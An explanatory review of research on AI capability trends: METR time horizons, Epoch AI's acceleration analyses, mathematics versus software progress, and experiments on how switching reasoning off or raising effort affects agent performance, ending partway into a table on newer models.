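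The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned another assumption in METR's formula, that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Under that assumption, making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty whatever its original length. They instead fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to the straight line elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with a small gain in ability, but the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires a much larger gain. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight line on all 12 measures they tried.

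The time horizons of GPT-4o, o1-preview and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet all fall in the flat stretch, so o1-preview's extra 10 or 15 minutes over GPT-4o, taken literally, are weak evidence of greater ability.

A comparison with mathematics does not depend on the horizons being accurate in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated an ability score for each model, equivalent to α in the formula, and found that a simple rescaling of these scores reproduced METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight line uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so the flat stretch affects it only slightly. The published series tracks ability well even where it is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do, so a faster rise in the series still means that ability grew faster.

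Another objection is that the method itself produces the steady exponential growth. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. This is partly right, because on a logarithmic scale a steady rise in the number of solved tasks appears as steady multiplication of the horizon. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the formula does not contain release dates, so METR has to observe whether models solve more tasks each year, and how many more. shash42's other point is harder to answer. Developers try to improve on this kind of task, so the series may overstate progress on software work that they do not train for.

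Projecting the trend forward is riskier than describing the past. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves that matched the existing data equally well but diverged sharply afterward. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons may be much shorter outside the benchmark.

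The 80% horizons deserve more caution than the 50% ones. METR explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit short and long tasks separately, so a model that improves on long tasks may get a flatter curve, and therefore a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short tasks. METR's first figures for Opus 4.6 gave an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, the ratio was between a fifth and a sixth. That difference could come partly from real unreliability on short tasks and partly from the shape of the curve.

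### Mathematics and software accelerated together

In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared METR's series with a measure of mathematics over the same period. It used four measures in all:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon covers software and research tasks.
- A mathematics index combines results on MATH, the OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath, which contains much harder problems, and contests collected by the MathArena project.
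- A fourth index uses WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form the model's chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The method puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so the index could keep rising after models had solved nearly every AIME question. It also makes the mathematics and software measures more alike than they look, because on both scales a straight line over time means that the odds of success on a fixed task grow by a constant factor each year.

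Epoch AI then tested which of eight curves best described progress. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once at any date. The other five accelerated smoothly, ranging from a curve barely steeper than a line to one that would reach infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict the following six months, and measured the error, repeating these steps as it added each new observation. A curve that only fitted chance variation in the earlier data would do badly on this test.

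On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The two separate lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. For the time horizon, the doubling time is

$$T_{\text{double}} = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{slope of } \ln h}$$

so a slope two to three times as steep cuts the doubling time to between a half and a third. A horizon that used to double every eight months, for example, would then double every three to four.

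This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models brought progress mainly in mathematics, because the software trend should then have kept its old slope. The mathematics index and METR's horizons use different tasks, and both show the acceleration. The general index adds less support than it may appear to, because it also includes mathematics and coding benchmarks.

Similar acceleration can still produce different gains. Epoch AI compared each measure with its own past, so a domain that used to improve slowly could triple its pace and still be the slower one. The one-time jump may also have differed, since the launch scores of o1 and R1 suggest it was much larger in mathematics than in software. The trends show that software then also improved faster than it had before. A comparison made in January 2025 would have come after the jump but before most of the later growth.

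The trends also cannot show that written reasoning caused the acceleration. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months, developers began to use much more computation for answering, used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and released models that write reasoning tokens. A model that practiced thousands of software tasks by reinforcement learning might have become a better agent even if it wrote little reasoning. The date of the change is also uncertain. On each measure taken alone, some of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted progress about as well as the two lines did, and those curves don't assume a sudden change when reasoning models arrived.

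WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on work under such tight limits. Reasoning models can also write long chains of thought on WeirdML, so progress there should have sped up if written reasoning were enough to speed it up on any programming task. The lack of a speedup is some evidence that training on similar tasks caused the speedups elsewhere. But the WeirdML index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

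Epoch AI cautioned, as it had in its earlier comparison of benchmarks, that these results come mostly from work with easily checked answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### Which domains grew fastest

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* had already compared domains in July 2025. It took published scores from nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for the tasks, and fitted the same logistic curve. Its figures are for models from early 2025.

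| Domain | Doubling time | 50% time horizon in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | about 3 months | in the range of 50 to 200 minutes |
| Software and research (METR's own tasks) | about 4 months | about 100 minutes |
| Visual computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | similar to the two above | 40 to 100 times shorter |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | about 20 months | not comparable |

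A doubling time of three months means sixteenfold growth in a year, and four months means eightfold. METR called the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy, so this difference may not be a real lead for mathematics. No one had timed people on the Mock AIME questions, so METR estimated the times from the exam's limit of 180 minutes for 15 questions. It assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives a range of about 5 to 24 minutes. It then adjusted for failed attempts by dividing by the success rate. METR estimated that a strong contestant solves the last question only one time in ten, so 24 minutes became four hours. METR did not make this correction in its original software horizons.

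Horizons from different tests are therefore a poor way to compare levels of ability. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reached a similar view after applying METR's formula to Project Euler, a collection of mathematics problems that people usually solve by writing programs. A different formula, in which success decays exponentially with the time people need, ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people and problems chosen, not as fixed properties of a model that hold across different kinds of task.

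Computer use was the large exception in METR's comparison. In OSWorld, a model operates an ordinary desktop by looking at images of the screen, and in WebArena, it works on websites through the text and structure of the page. In March 2025, the horizon on these tests was roughly two minutes, about 50 times shorter than in mathematics or software. It was growing about as fast as elsewhere, so computer use was about two years behind.

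Poor reasoning may have had little to do with these weak results. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and a better plan doesn't help a model that misses the button. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the weak results on WebArena, however, where models could read the page directly. If the growth continued, the gap in level should have narrowed considerably since then. Doubling every four months from March 2025 would have brought the horizon for computer use above an hour by December 2026.

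METR left video understanding out of the trend lines because the time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder, and longer videos were hardly more difficult for the models. Growth in the horizon was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain METR examined, including self-driving.

The balance between mathematics and software also varies by developer. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Epoch AI calculated separate versions of its capabilities index for software and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on software than their general index would predict, and lower on mathematics. The software advantage appeared in most generations and continued in recent models. The mathematics deficit may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

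These indexes show that two models of equal general ability can have different relative strengths in software and mathematics. Because they rank models against each other, they cannot show that Claude is better at software than at mathematics in absolute terms. Compared with other models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 was already stronger in software than in mathematics, and Claude models still were in May 2026, more than a year after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking mode. Part of the early gap between OpenAI's o1 and Claude may therefore reflect what each company wanted its models to do well.

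### Where mathematics stands in December 2026

Mathematics contest problems no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. AFP (2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a far harder contest than the AIME.

Research mathematics has changed even more. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in a single year was four. METR's time horizons also grew quickly in 2026, but software has no comparable list of famous problems that had gone unsolved for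 decades, so the two fields' progress cannot be compared directly.

Some of the new mathematics came from a model that received little more than the question. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that in October OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 of them. Other results came from agents. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of a well-known set of predictions in number theory.

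A computer checked the main theorems in that work. When an agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean, the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow, and the agent can repair that step before continuing, much as a software agent responds to a failed test. Mathematics and agent work were clearly different when mathematics meant AIME questions and agent work meant small bug fixes, but research mathematics done by teams of agents is both.

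## What happens to agents when reasoning is switched off or turned up?

Switching reasoning off in a single model usually lowers its agent scores by a few points and its contest mathematics scores by far more. This is a cleaner test than comparing two models, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because the model's knowledge and training stay the same. Only the prompt may need to change. In DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, the non-reasoning prompt already contains the marker that ends a chain of thought, so the model goes straight to its answer.

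Switching reasoning off only stops the model from writing a separate chain of thought. It can still work in steps inside its answer or, as an agent, in its remarks between tool calls. The drop in performance also reflects how much one model has learned to depend on reasoning, which may be more than the task requires.

### Mathematics and agent tests in the same model

Published results for the first models that could run with or without extended thinking provide only half of the data needed for this comparison. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said extended thinking notably improved the model's performance in mathematics and science. R&D World listed the model's scores as 61.3% and 80.0% on the 2024 AIME, and 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified, or 70.3% with a custom harness. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that the 80.0% came from running extended thinking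 in parallel, while the 70.3% on software used no extended thinking.

DeepSeek's model card for DeepSeek-V3.1, also from 2025, has the same gap. It gives AIME scores for both modes but a software score only with reasoning off, because the model could make ordinary tool calls only in that mode. With reasoning off, the model scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified. An updated R1, which always reasons, scored 44.6% in DeepSeek's tests.

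Two later reports cover agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares results on seven agent tests with reasoning on and off, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives scores for two models at three settings: no reasoning, High and Max. The table shows each model's score with reasoning off and at its highest setting, followed by the odds ratio.

| Model | Contest mathematics | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Toolathlon |
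|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 66.3% → 93.1% (6.9) | 66.0% → no score | no score | no score |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | no score → 93.1% | 72.1% → 73.1% (1.05) | 37.1% → 46.4% (1.5) | 25.6% → 35.2% (1.6) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% → 94.8% (26) | 73.7% → 79.0% (1.3) | 49.1% → 56.9% (1.4) | 40.7% → 47.8% (1.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.7% → 95.2% (43) | 73.6% → 80.6% (1.5) | 59.1% → 67.9% (1.5) | 46.3% → 51.8% (1.2) |

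The mathematics test is the 2024 AIME for V3.1, the 2025 AIME for V3.2 and, for the V4 models, the February 2026 HMMT, which is a harder high-school contest. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and Toolathlon consists of long tasks that use many tools.

In V4-Pro, reasoning multiplied the odds of success by 43 on mathematics and by no more than 1.5 on the three agent tests. The gain on MCP-Atlas was similarly small, from 69.4% without reasoning to 73.6% at Max. Contest programming again resembled mathematics more than software repair, with V4-Pro rising from 56.8% to 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, an odds ratio of 11. Differences between the models being compared therefore do not fully explain the early gap between mathematics and software.

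The exact size of the mathematics gain is less certain, because some mathematics answers may have been cut short. DeepSeek limited V4 to a context of 8,000 tokens on mathematics with reasoning off, compared with 128,000 at High and 384,000 at Max. On the software and command-line tests, the limit was 512,000. V4-Pro, the stronger model overall, also scored below the smaller Flash on mathematics with reasoning off, which suggests that this score depends partly on how each model lays out its answer. But for the mathematics gain to be as small as the software gain, V4-Pro would have needed about 93% with reasoning off instead of 31.7%. Shortened answers are unlikely to explain that large a difference.

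Another condition has the opposite effect, probably raising the "off" scores in mathematics above what direct answering would give. DeepSeek's mathematics prompt asked the model to reason step by step even with reasoning off, so the model could write out its working in the answer. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the small open model Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens and scored 63% on the 2024 AIME with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it still wrote 4,062 tokens and scored 24%. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B with reasoning off wrote nearly three times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no reasoning mode, and a judge model classified Qwen3-8B's answers as implicit reasoning.

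Flawed tests could make the software gain look smaller than it is. If V4-Pro passed none of the 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI found flawed, then reasoning more than tripled its odds of passing the rest, compared with a 50% increase in its odds across all tasks. That would still be far below the gain in mathematics.

SWE-bench Verified may also be an unusually insensitive test. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% on it across several harnesses, with reasoning on or off. It gained much more from reasoning on tests with unfamiliar tools. On MCP-Mark, which uses real tool servers, its score rose from 26.5% to 38.0% with reasoning on, an odds ratio of 1.7, even though long reasoning often pushed it past its context limit.

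### Deleting an agent's reasoning as it works

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) deleted a model's reasoning directly instead of changing a setting. They used Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that shows its complete chain of thought. At each turn, a second language model marked passages in the new reasoning that repeated earlier information or added nothing. The software deleted those passages, and Kimi-K3 rewrote its reply and tool call from what remained. Later turns built on the shortened version. In a separate condition, the software deleted all of the reasoning.

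| What the software deleted | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All reasoning | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The odds ratios for having the reasoning, compared with losing all of it, are:

$$\text{SWE-bench Verified: } \frac{0.89/0.11}{0.73/0.27} \approx 3.0 \qquad\qquad \text{MCP-Atlas: } \frac{0.65/0.35}{0.56/0.44} \approx 1.5$$

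The software figure is twice V4-Pro's and is the strongest evidence here that reasoning matters for repairing code. Without reasoning, Kimi-K3 still solved 73% of the tasks, down from 89%. In the middle condition, it did about as well as with full reasoning while writing little more than half as much text, which shows that the length of a chain of thought is a poor measure of how much useful reasoning it contains.

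Kimi-K3's dependence on reasoning may explain part of the larger drop. DeepSeek tested its models in a built-in mode without reasoning, whereas Zeng and colleagues deleted reasoning that Kimi-K3 had already produced and would normally have used. They also noticed that Kimi-K3 often tried to write out a project's original fix from memory, though it later abandoned the attempt. Some of the deleted reasoning may therefore have been recall.

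The judge model sometimes marked useful text as redundant. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues stopped Kimi-K3 partway through a task, deleted the text the judge had marked redundant up to that point and let it continue. On SWE-bench Verified, doing this a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through did not change the share of tasks solved. On MCP-Atlas, deletion after the first turn lowered the share from 75.3% to 65.6%, about as large a drop as removing all of Kimi-K3's reasoning throughout a task. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way, although the typical deletion was only 111 tokens. The text Kimi-K3 wrote at the start, when it was choosing among unfamiliar tools, evidently mattered more than the judge model's labels implied.

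Zeng and colleagues also examined single actions. They took a point in the middle of a task and had Kimi-K3 produce its next turn 16 times with its earlier reasoning in the context and 16 times without it. They then tested whether the two sets of actions differed by more than chance. To compare two actions, they measured how few words the actions had in common:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|T(a) \cap T(b)|}{|T(a) \cup T(b)|}$$

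Here T(a) is the set of tokens in action a, so identical actions have a distance of 0 and actions that share no tokens have a distance of 1. Deleting all earlier reasoning significantly changed the next action at 25.0% of the points on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas. Deleting only the redundant parts changed it at 3.0% and 10.5%. This kind of test gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time, so chance alone could produce the 3.0%.

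At most points, then, Kimi-K3 would have done much the same thing without its earlier reasoning. The files, commands and test results still in its context were usually enough to continue from. But Kimi-K3 could still reason before each new action, so this experiment measured the value of keeping earlier reasoning in context, not the value of reasoning before acting.

### Where the deliberation goes

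Zeng and colleagues also ran Kimi-K3 at four levels of reasoning effort (none, low, high and max) on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas, tau2-bench and Claw-Eval, a general test of agents. The success rate rose slightly from none to low, then from 69.7% at low to 78.4% at high, an odds ratio of 1.6. At max, Kimi-K3 wrote 0.8 million more tokens than at high, with no measurable gain.

The small difference between none and low is misleading, because Kimi-K3 wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its replies and tool calls with reasoning off as it did at low, on both SWE-bench Verified and the retail part of tau2-bench. Across all the tasks, switching from none to low reduced total tokens by 1.48 million, even counting the added reasoning. Turning reasoning off did not simply make the agent deliberate less.

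Zeng and colleagues sorted each turn's reasoning and visible output into eight kinds of work to find out what the extra text was for. The share of visible text that interpreted tool results was largest when reasoning was off, and it fell in every set of tasks once reasoning was on. With reasoning off, Kimi-K3 apparently did some of its thinking in the visible text. A developer who wanted to limit an agent's deliberation would have to limit this text too, and the comparison of the "none" and "low" reasoning settings does not show how much that would hurt the agent's performance.

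The same sorting shows how agents use additional effort. The largest increase was in checking results on SWE-bench Verified, in looking things up on tau2-bench, and in interpreting what came back on MCP-Atlas. The share of reasoning spent on deriving conclusions from information already at hand, through arithmetic or inference, which makes up most of a solution to an AIME problem, fell or stayed nearly the same on every benchmark. More reasoning therefore seems to help agents mostly by making them more careful about their surroundings, and much less through long derivations.

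As reasoning effort rose, Kimi-K3 took about the same number of turns on tau2-bench but reasoned longer in each one. On SWE-bench Verified, it took more turns, so part of the gain there may come from the additional actions.

An agent that cannot reason may also compensate by taking more actions, if its harness allows it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, in three harnesses on 45 hard tasks with reasoning switched off. The server blocked the marker that opens a chain of thought, so the model was the same in all three.

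- In mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness, the success rate fell by 11.1 points. Ten tasks got worse and two got better. The model took fewer steps than before.
- In Claude Code, success stayed about the same, and the median number of steps rose from 103.5 to 126.
- In OpenCode, success also stayed about the same, and the median rose from 56 to 78.5.

A second model, HY4-Preview, solved 23 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code with reasoning and 18 without, in a single run for each setting. The result for Qwen still means that a score with reasoning off depends on the harness as well as the model.

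### From no effect to collapse

Some agent tests show no benefit from reasoning. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) compared two large models, alias3-max and Mistral Large 4, on 171 guided steps from 40 cybersecurity challenges. The author's own company, Alias Robotics, makes alias3-max, which completed 97 steps with reasoning at maximum effort and 96 with it off. Mistral Large 4 completed 93 in both settings.

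Each result comes from one attempt per step with one random seed. An odds ratio of 1.5, like Kimi-K3's on MCP-Atlas, would have added about 16 steps for each model. Chance could hide a gain of that size in one model but is less likely to in both. The test's design may be a better explanation, because it broke each challenge into guided steps, which leaves less planning to the model, and allowed only five rounds of action per step. Alias3-max did finish more whole challenges with reasoning, 17 compared with 13, while Mistral Large 4 finished 14 either way.

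At the other extreme, some agents barely work without reasoning. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) reports success rates on SWE-bench Verified of 12.4% and 15.8% for two ways of managing an agent's reasoning. With reasoning disabled, the success rate was 0.03%, even though the agent averaged 44 steps per task, more than with either method. *SHERLOC* (2026) tested versions of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with and without reasoning on finding the code responsible for a bug. The version with reasoning found 74.0% of the relevant places, and the version without it found 10.2%.

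These collapses are weak evidence of how much reasoning the work needs. In SHERLOC's test, 87% of the attempts without reasoning produced no valid output because the model could not keep to the required sequence of tool calls. A developer could probably fix much of this kind of failure by training the model to use the tools without reasoning, as DeepSeek did with V3.1. SHERLOC also compares two separately trained models rather than one model with reasoning switched on and off.

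Most results fall between these extremes, and they vary with the task even for one model. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on controlling a simulated smart home. Among the simple tasks, switching reasoning off lowered success from 74% to 48% on requests that depended on remembering the user's preferences, from 91% to 73% on direct commands to devices, and by only 2 points on questions about the state of the home. It raised success by 2 points on ambiguous requests of moderate difficulty.

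*AgentWebBench* (2026) found a similar split in the same model. When several agents had to cooperate on a web search, the score was 33.4% with reasoning and 12.3% without. On deep research, where agents write longer reports, the two modes scored about the same, possibly in part because the scoring rated the reports' clarity and insight. In *VitaBench* (2025), a test of agents that handle everyday services, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by between 1 and 6 points in each of four sets of tasks, but the model never completed much more than a quarter of the tasks in any set.

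Averaging across agent tests hides this variation. Losses were larger on tests where the agent had to keep track of a user's preferences or coordinate with other agents, as paid work often requires.

### Turning effort up

Many users will keep reasoning on and choose how much to use, but the point at which more reasoning stops helping varies by model and task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got most of its mathematics gain by the High setting, where it scored 94.0% on the HMMT. Moving from High to Max added 1.2 points on the HMMT, 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, but lowered the MCP-Atlas score by 0.6. The same step raised the smaller V4-Flash from 53.5% to 73.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

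Zeng and colleagues found that when Kimi-K3's reasoning setting was raised from low to high, 69% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change and 27% to failures that became successes. From high to max, the shares were 81% and 12%. On tasks that Kimi-K3 solved at both high and max, max used 1.62 times as many tokens as high. The judge model classified only about a third of the reasoning at max as redundant, so most of the text contributed to the task without changing whether the agent succeeded.

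Reasoning effort seems to help more with finding security flaws. In *SWE-Test* (2026), an agent has to predict an input that triggers a vulnerability. With feedback on its attempts, GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, succeeded in 25.0% of trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. From low to high effort, the odds ratio was 1.9 with feedback and 3.1 without. Each setting had only 60 trials, and the second ratio compares 4 successes with 11, so the difference between the two ratios could easily be chance.

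The content of the reasoning can matter as much as the amount. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, a harness that makes a model reason about what the code does at four stages of a repair. The experimenters tested one model, MiniMax-M3, on a subset of SWE-Bench Pro and added the reasoning one stage at a time. The success rate rose from 53% with no required reasoning to 56%, 58%, 61% and then 68%, an overall odds ratio of 1.9. The largest gain came from having the model work out inputs and expected outputs before it wrote tests. Without the required reasoning, DeskCheck did no better than mini-SWE-agent, so the rest of the harness does not explain the gain.

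The largest effect of reasoning effort on software comes from an observational study of a single task. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had coding agents build the same web application many times from a detailed specification for a shared board where a team posts and discusses notes. Mehta checked 14 features of each version, and when one failed, described the fault to the agent and let it try again.

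Claude Opus 4.7 ran 18 times at high effort and 18 times at xHigh, the next setting up. At high effort, 5 of the 18 versions of the application worked completely on the first try, compared with 16 of 18 at xHigh, an odds ratio of about 21. The agents needed 16 corrections in total at high effort and 3 at xHigh. Most of the faults at high effort were in installing the application or packaging it to run on another machine, and an agent can often prevent such faults by checking its work.

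The average final score rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42, because the agents could repair nearly every fault once Mehta pointed it out. SWE-bench Verified and Mehta's first-try count measure different things. A run counted as perfect only if all 14 features worked immediately, so a few faults spread over many runs kept most of them from being perfect. The first-try count is more useful to a customer who has to find and report each fault.

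Mehta's result is limited because one person did the functional grading, Mehta did not assign the settings at random, and reasoning was never off. In the basic setup, agents wrote about the same number of tokens per session at high and xHigh effort. Sessions at high effort included more repairs, so agents at xHigh may have written more before handing over their first version, but the totals don't show whether they did.

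The gain also disappeared when Mehta added a paragraph to the request asking for a polished visual design. Only 1 of 6 versions worked on the first try at high effort, and 1 of 6 at xHigh. The agents wrote more elaborate interfaces, and the extra reasoning did not prevent the faults that came with them.

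## Can acting and getting feedback stand in for thinking?

Acting can often replace written reasoning if actions are quick and safe to undo and their results are informative. With reasoning off, the Qwen model tested in three harnesses kept its success rate in two of them, but took about 20% more steps in one and about 40% more in the other.

A model can check whether an edit fixes a bug by tracing the code line by line in its chain of thought, or by making the edit and running the test. If it runs the test, the computer does the tracing and the harness adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each action and observation is therefore a serial step, because the model's next decision depends on the new result. The test may involve millions of machine operations, but the model can start it with a command of a few tokens.

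Actions can also bring in facts that thinking alone would not produce. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent booking a hotel, which may reason at length about one hotel and miss a better one that it would have found by looking further.

### One bug, two ways

*Second Thought* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in which a command-line program crashes when a user sets its timeout through an environment variable. The fix must not break other code that calls `load_config()`. Suppose the program crashes because environment variables always arrive as text, so it gets "30" instead of the number 30 and fails when it tries to add a number to it.

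An agent that reasons before acting reads the function and everything that calls it. It works out that the timeout value is text when it comes from the environment and a number when it comes from the settings file, so `load_config()` should convert it. It then checks whether a user could have set a value that isn't a number, and finds that the documentation allows "none" for no timeout. It writes one edit that covers both cases and runs the tests once.

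An agent that works in short cycles starts by running the program to see the crash. The error message gives a line number, so the agent converts the value on that line and runs the program again. It crashes again, at a different line that uses the same value. The agent moves the conversion into `load_config()`, and the third run works. For the fourth run, the agent runs the full test suite, which fails on "none". The agent adds that case, and the fifth run passes.

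Which method is faster depends mostly on how long a run takes. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that an agent's total time is no longer proportional to the number of tokens it writes, because tool time counts too:

$$t_{\text{all}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( t_{\text{gen}}^{(i)} + t_{\text{tool}}^{(i)} \right)$$

Here N is the number of steps, t_gen is the time the model spends writing in each step, and t_tool is the time the tool takes. Suppose one agent reasons for 6,000 tokens and then runs the tool once, while another goes through five short cycles, each with 300 tokens of writing and one run. If both write 50 tokens per second and a run takes s seconds, the first agent needs 120 + s seconds and the second needs 30 + 5s. The two times are equal when a run takes 22.5 seconds. With two-second runs, the short cycles take 40 seconds and the long reasoning takes about two minutes. With ten-minute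 runs, the short cycles take about 50 minutes and the long reasoning takes 12.

Short cycles also make the model process the earlier history again at every turn. Long reasoning risks a wrong prediction, which means more reasoning and another run. The second agent, which worked in short cycles, found the "none" case only because someone had written a test for it. Without that test, it would have delivered a faulty fix and the first agent would not.

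Human developers usually combine thinking with acting and getting feedback. *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, 2026) describes how they form a hypothesis about a problem's cause and revise it as test results and logs come in. Chen argues that current agents often read each result in isolation because they keep no clear record of their earlier assumptions.

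### Where acting is a poor substitute

Trial and error is a bad idea when an action is expensive or permanent, such as sending a payment or deleting a customer's records. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) notes that one bad decision can leave a web agent in a state it cannot recover from. The paper's method samples several votes on the next action and uses extra computation for deliberation only when the votes disagree.

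Acting also helps less when the result contains little information. On an AIME problem, a Python tool lets a model check its arithmetic but does not supply the idea for a solution. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to use tools on the AIME, graduate-level science questions and contest programming. Fewer, better-considered tool calls gave higher accuracy than either frequent calls or long reasoning with little tool use.

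### More steps or longer thoughts

Shen and colleagues directly compared the two ways of using a budget. They ran Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model from 2025, on 62 tasks from WebArena, the website test. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about six. Adding a short chain of thought before its actions raised the share of tasks it completed from 14.8% to 23.8%, an odds ratio of 1.8.

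The experimenters then added computation to the reasoning agent in three ways:

- When the agent declared the task finished, a prompt told it to pause, think again and continue if necessary. This raised success to 28% or slightly more.
- Before each action, a prompt told the agent to wait and think again, up to four times. Success leveled off at about 26%.
- At each step, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions and took the most common one. This cost the most and helped the least.

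Prompting the agent to think longer changed its action only 15% of the time, and mostly made it do the same subtasks in a different order. But a difference of two percentage points on 62 tasks is little more than one task. The first method also asked the agent to think again, so it added thinking as well as actions. Too many rechecks made the agent change correct answers to wrong ones.

The training experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence. Shen and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on web tasks, raising the step limit from 10 to 30 during training. On WebVoyager, a test of 427 tasks on real websites, success rose from 55.8% to 64.8%. The agent learned to take more steps while writing less reasoning in each one, even though the reward depended only on success. Allowing more steps did not help by itself, since a model trained with a limit of 30 from the start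 scored only 45.2%.

The trained agent still made mistakes that more thought might have prevented. In one case, it had to find a GitHub project from 2022, noted that the one it had found was from 2021, and submitted it anyway.

### Thinking about the environment instead of looking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that predict what their environment will do instead of checking. They collected about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without giving it the outcome of the repair. The signs of overthinking were continuing to plan without acting, issuing several dependent actions without waiting for results, and giving up or declaring success without checking.

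Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. Models with higher scores solved fewer tasks. This does not show that overthinking caused the failures, because small models also had high scores and would have solved fewer tasks anyway.

The name "overthinking score" is also misleading. OpenAI's o1 had a lower overthinking score at high reasoning effort than at low effort, and it solved more of the tasks (29.1% compared with 21.0%, an odds ratio of 1.5). More reasoning apparently made o1 more likely to interact with its environment. The interface mattered more than effort. When o1 could call tools in its built-in format instead of writing commands as ordinary text, it solved 47.7% of the tasks and its overthinking score fell by more than half.

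### Newer models

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 2026 models that already reason before each action. In one condition, they forced the models to reason longer at every step.

| Test and model | Success, normal → forced | Tokens written per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
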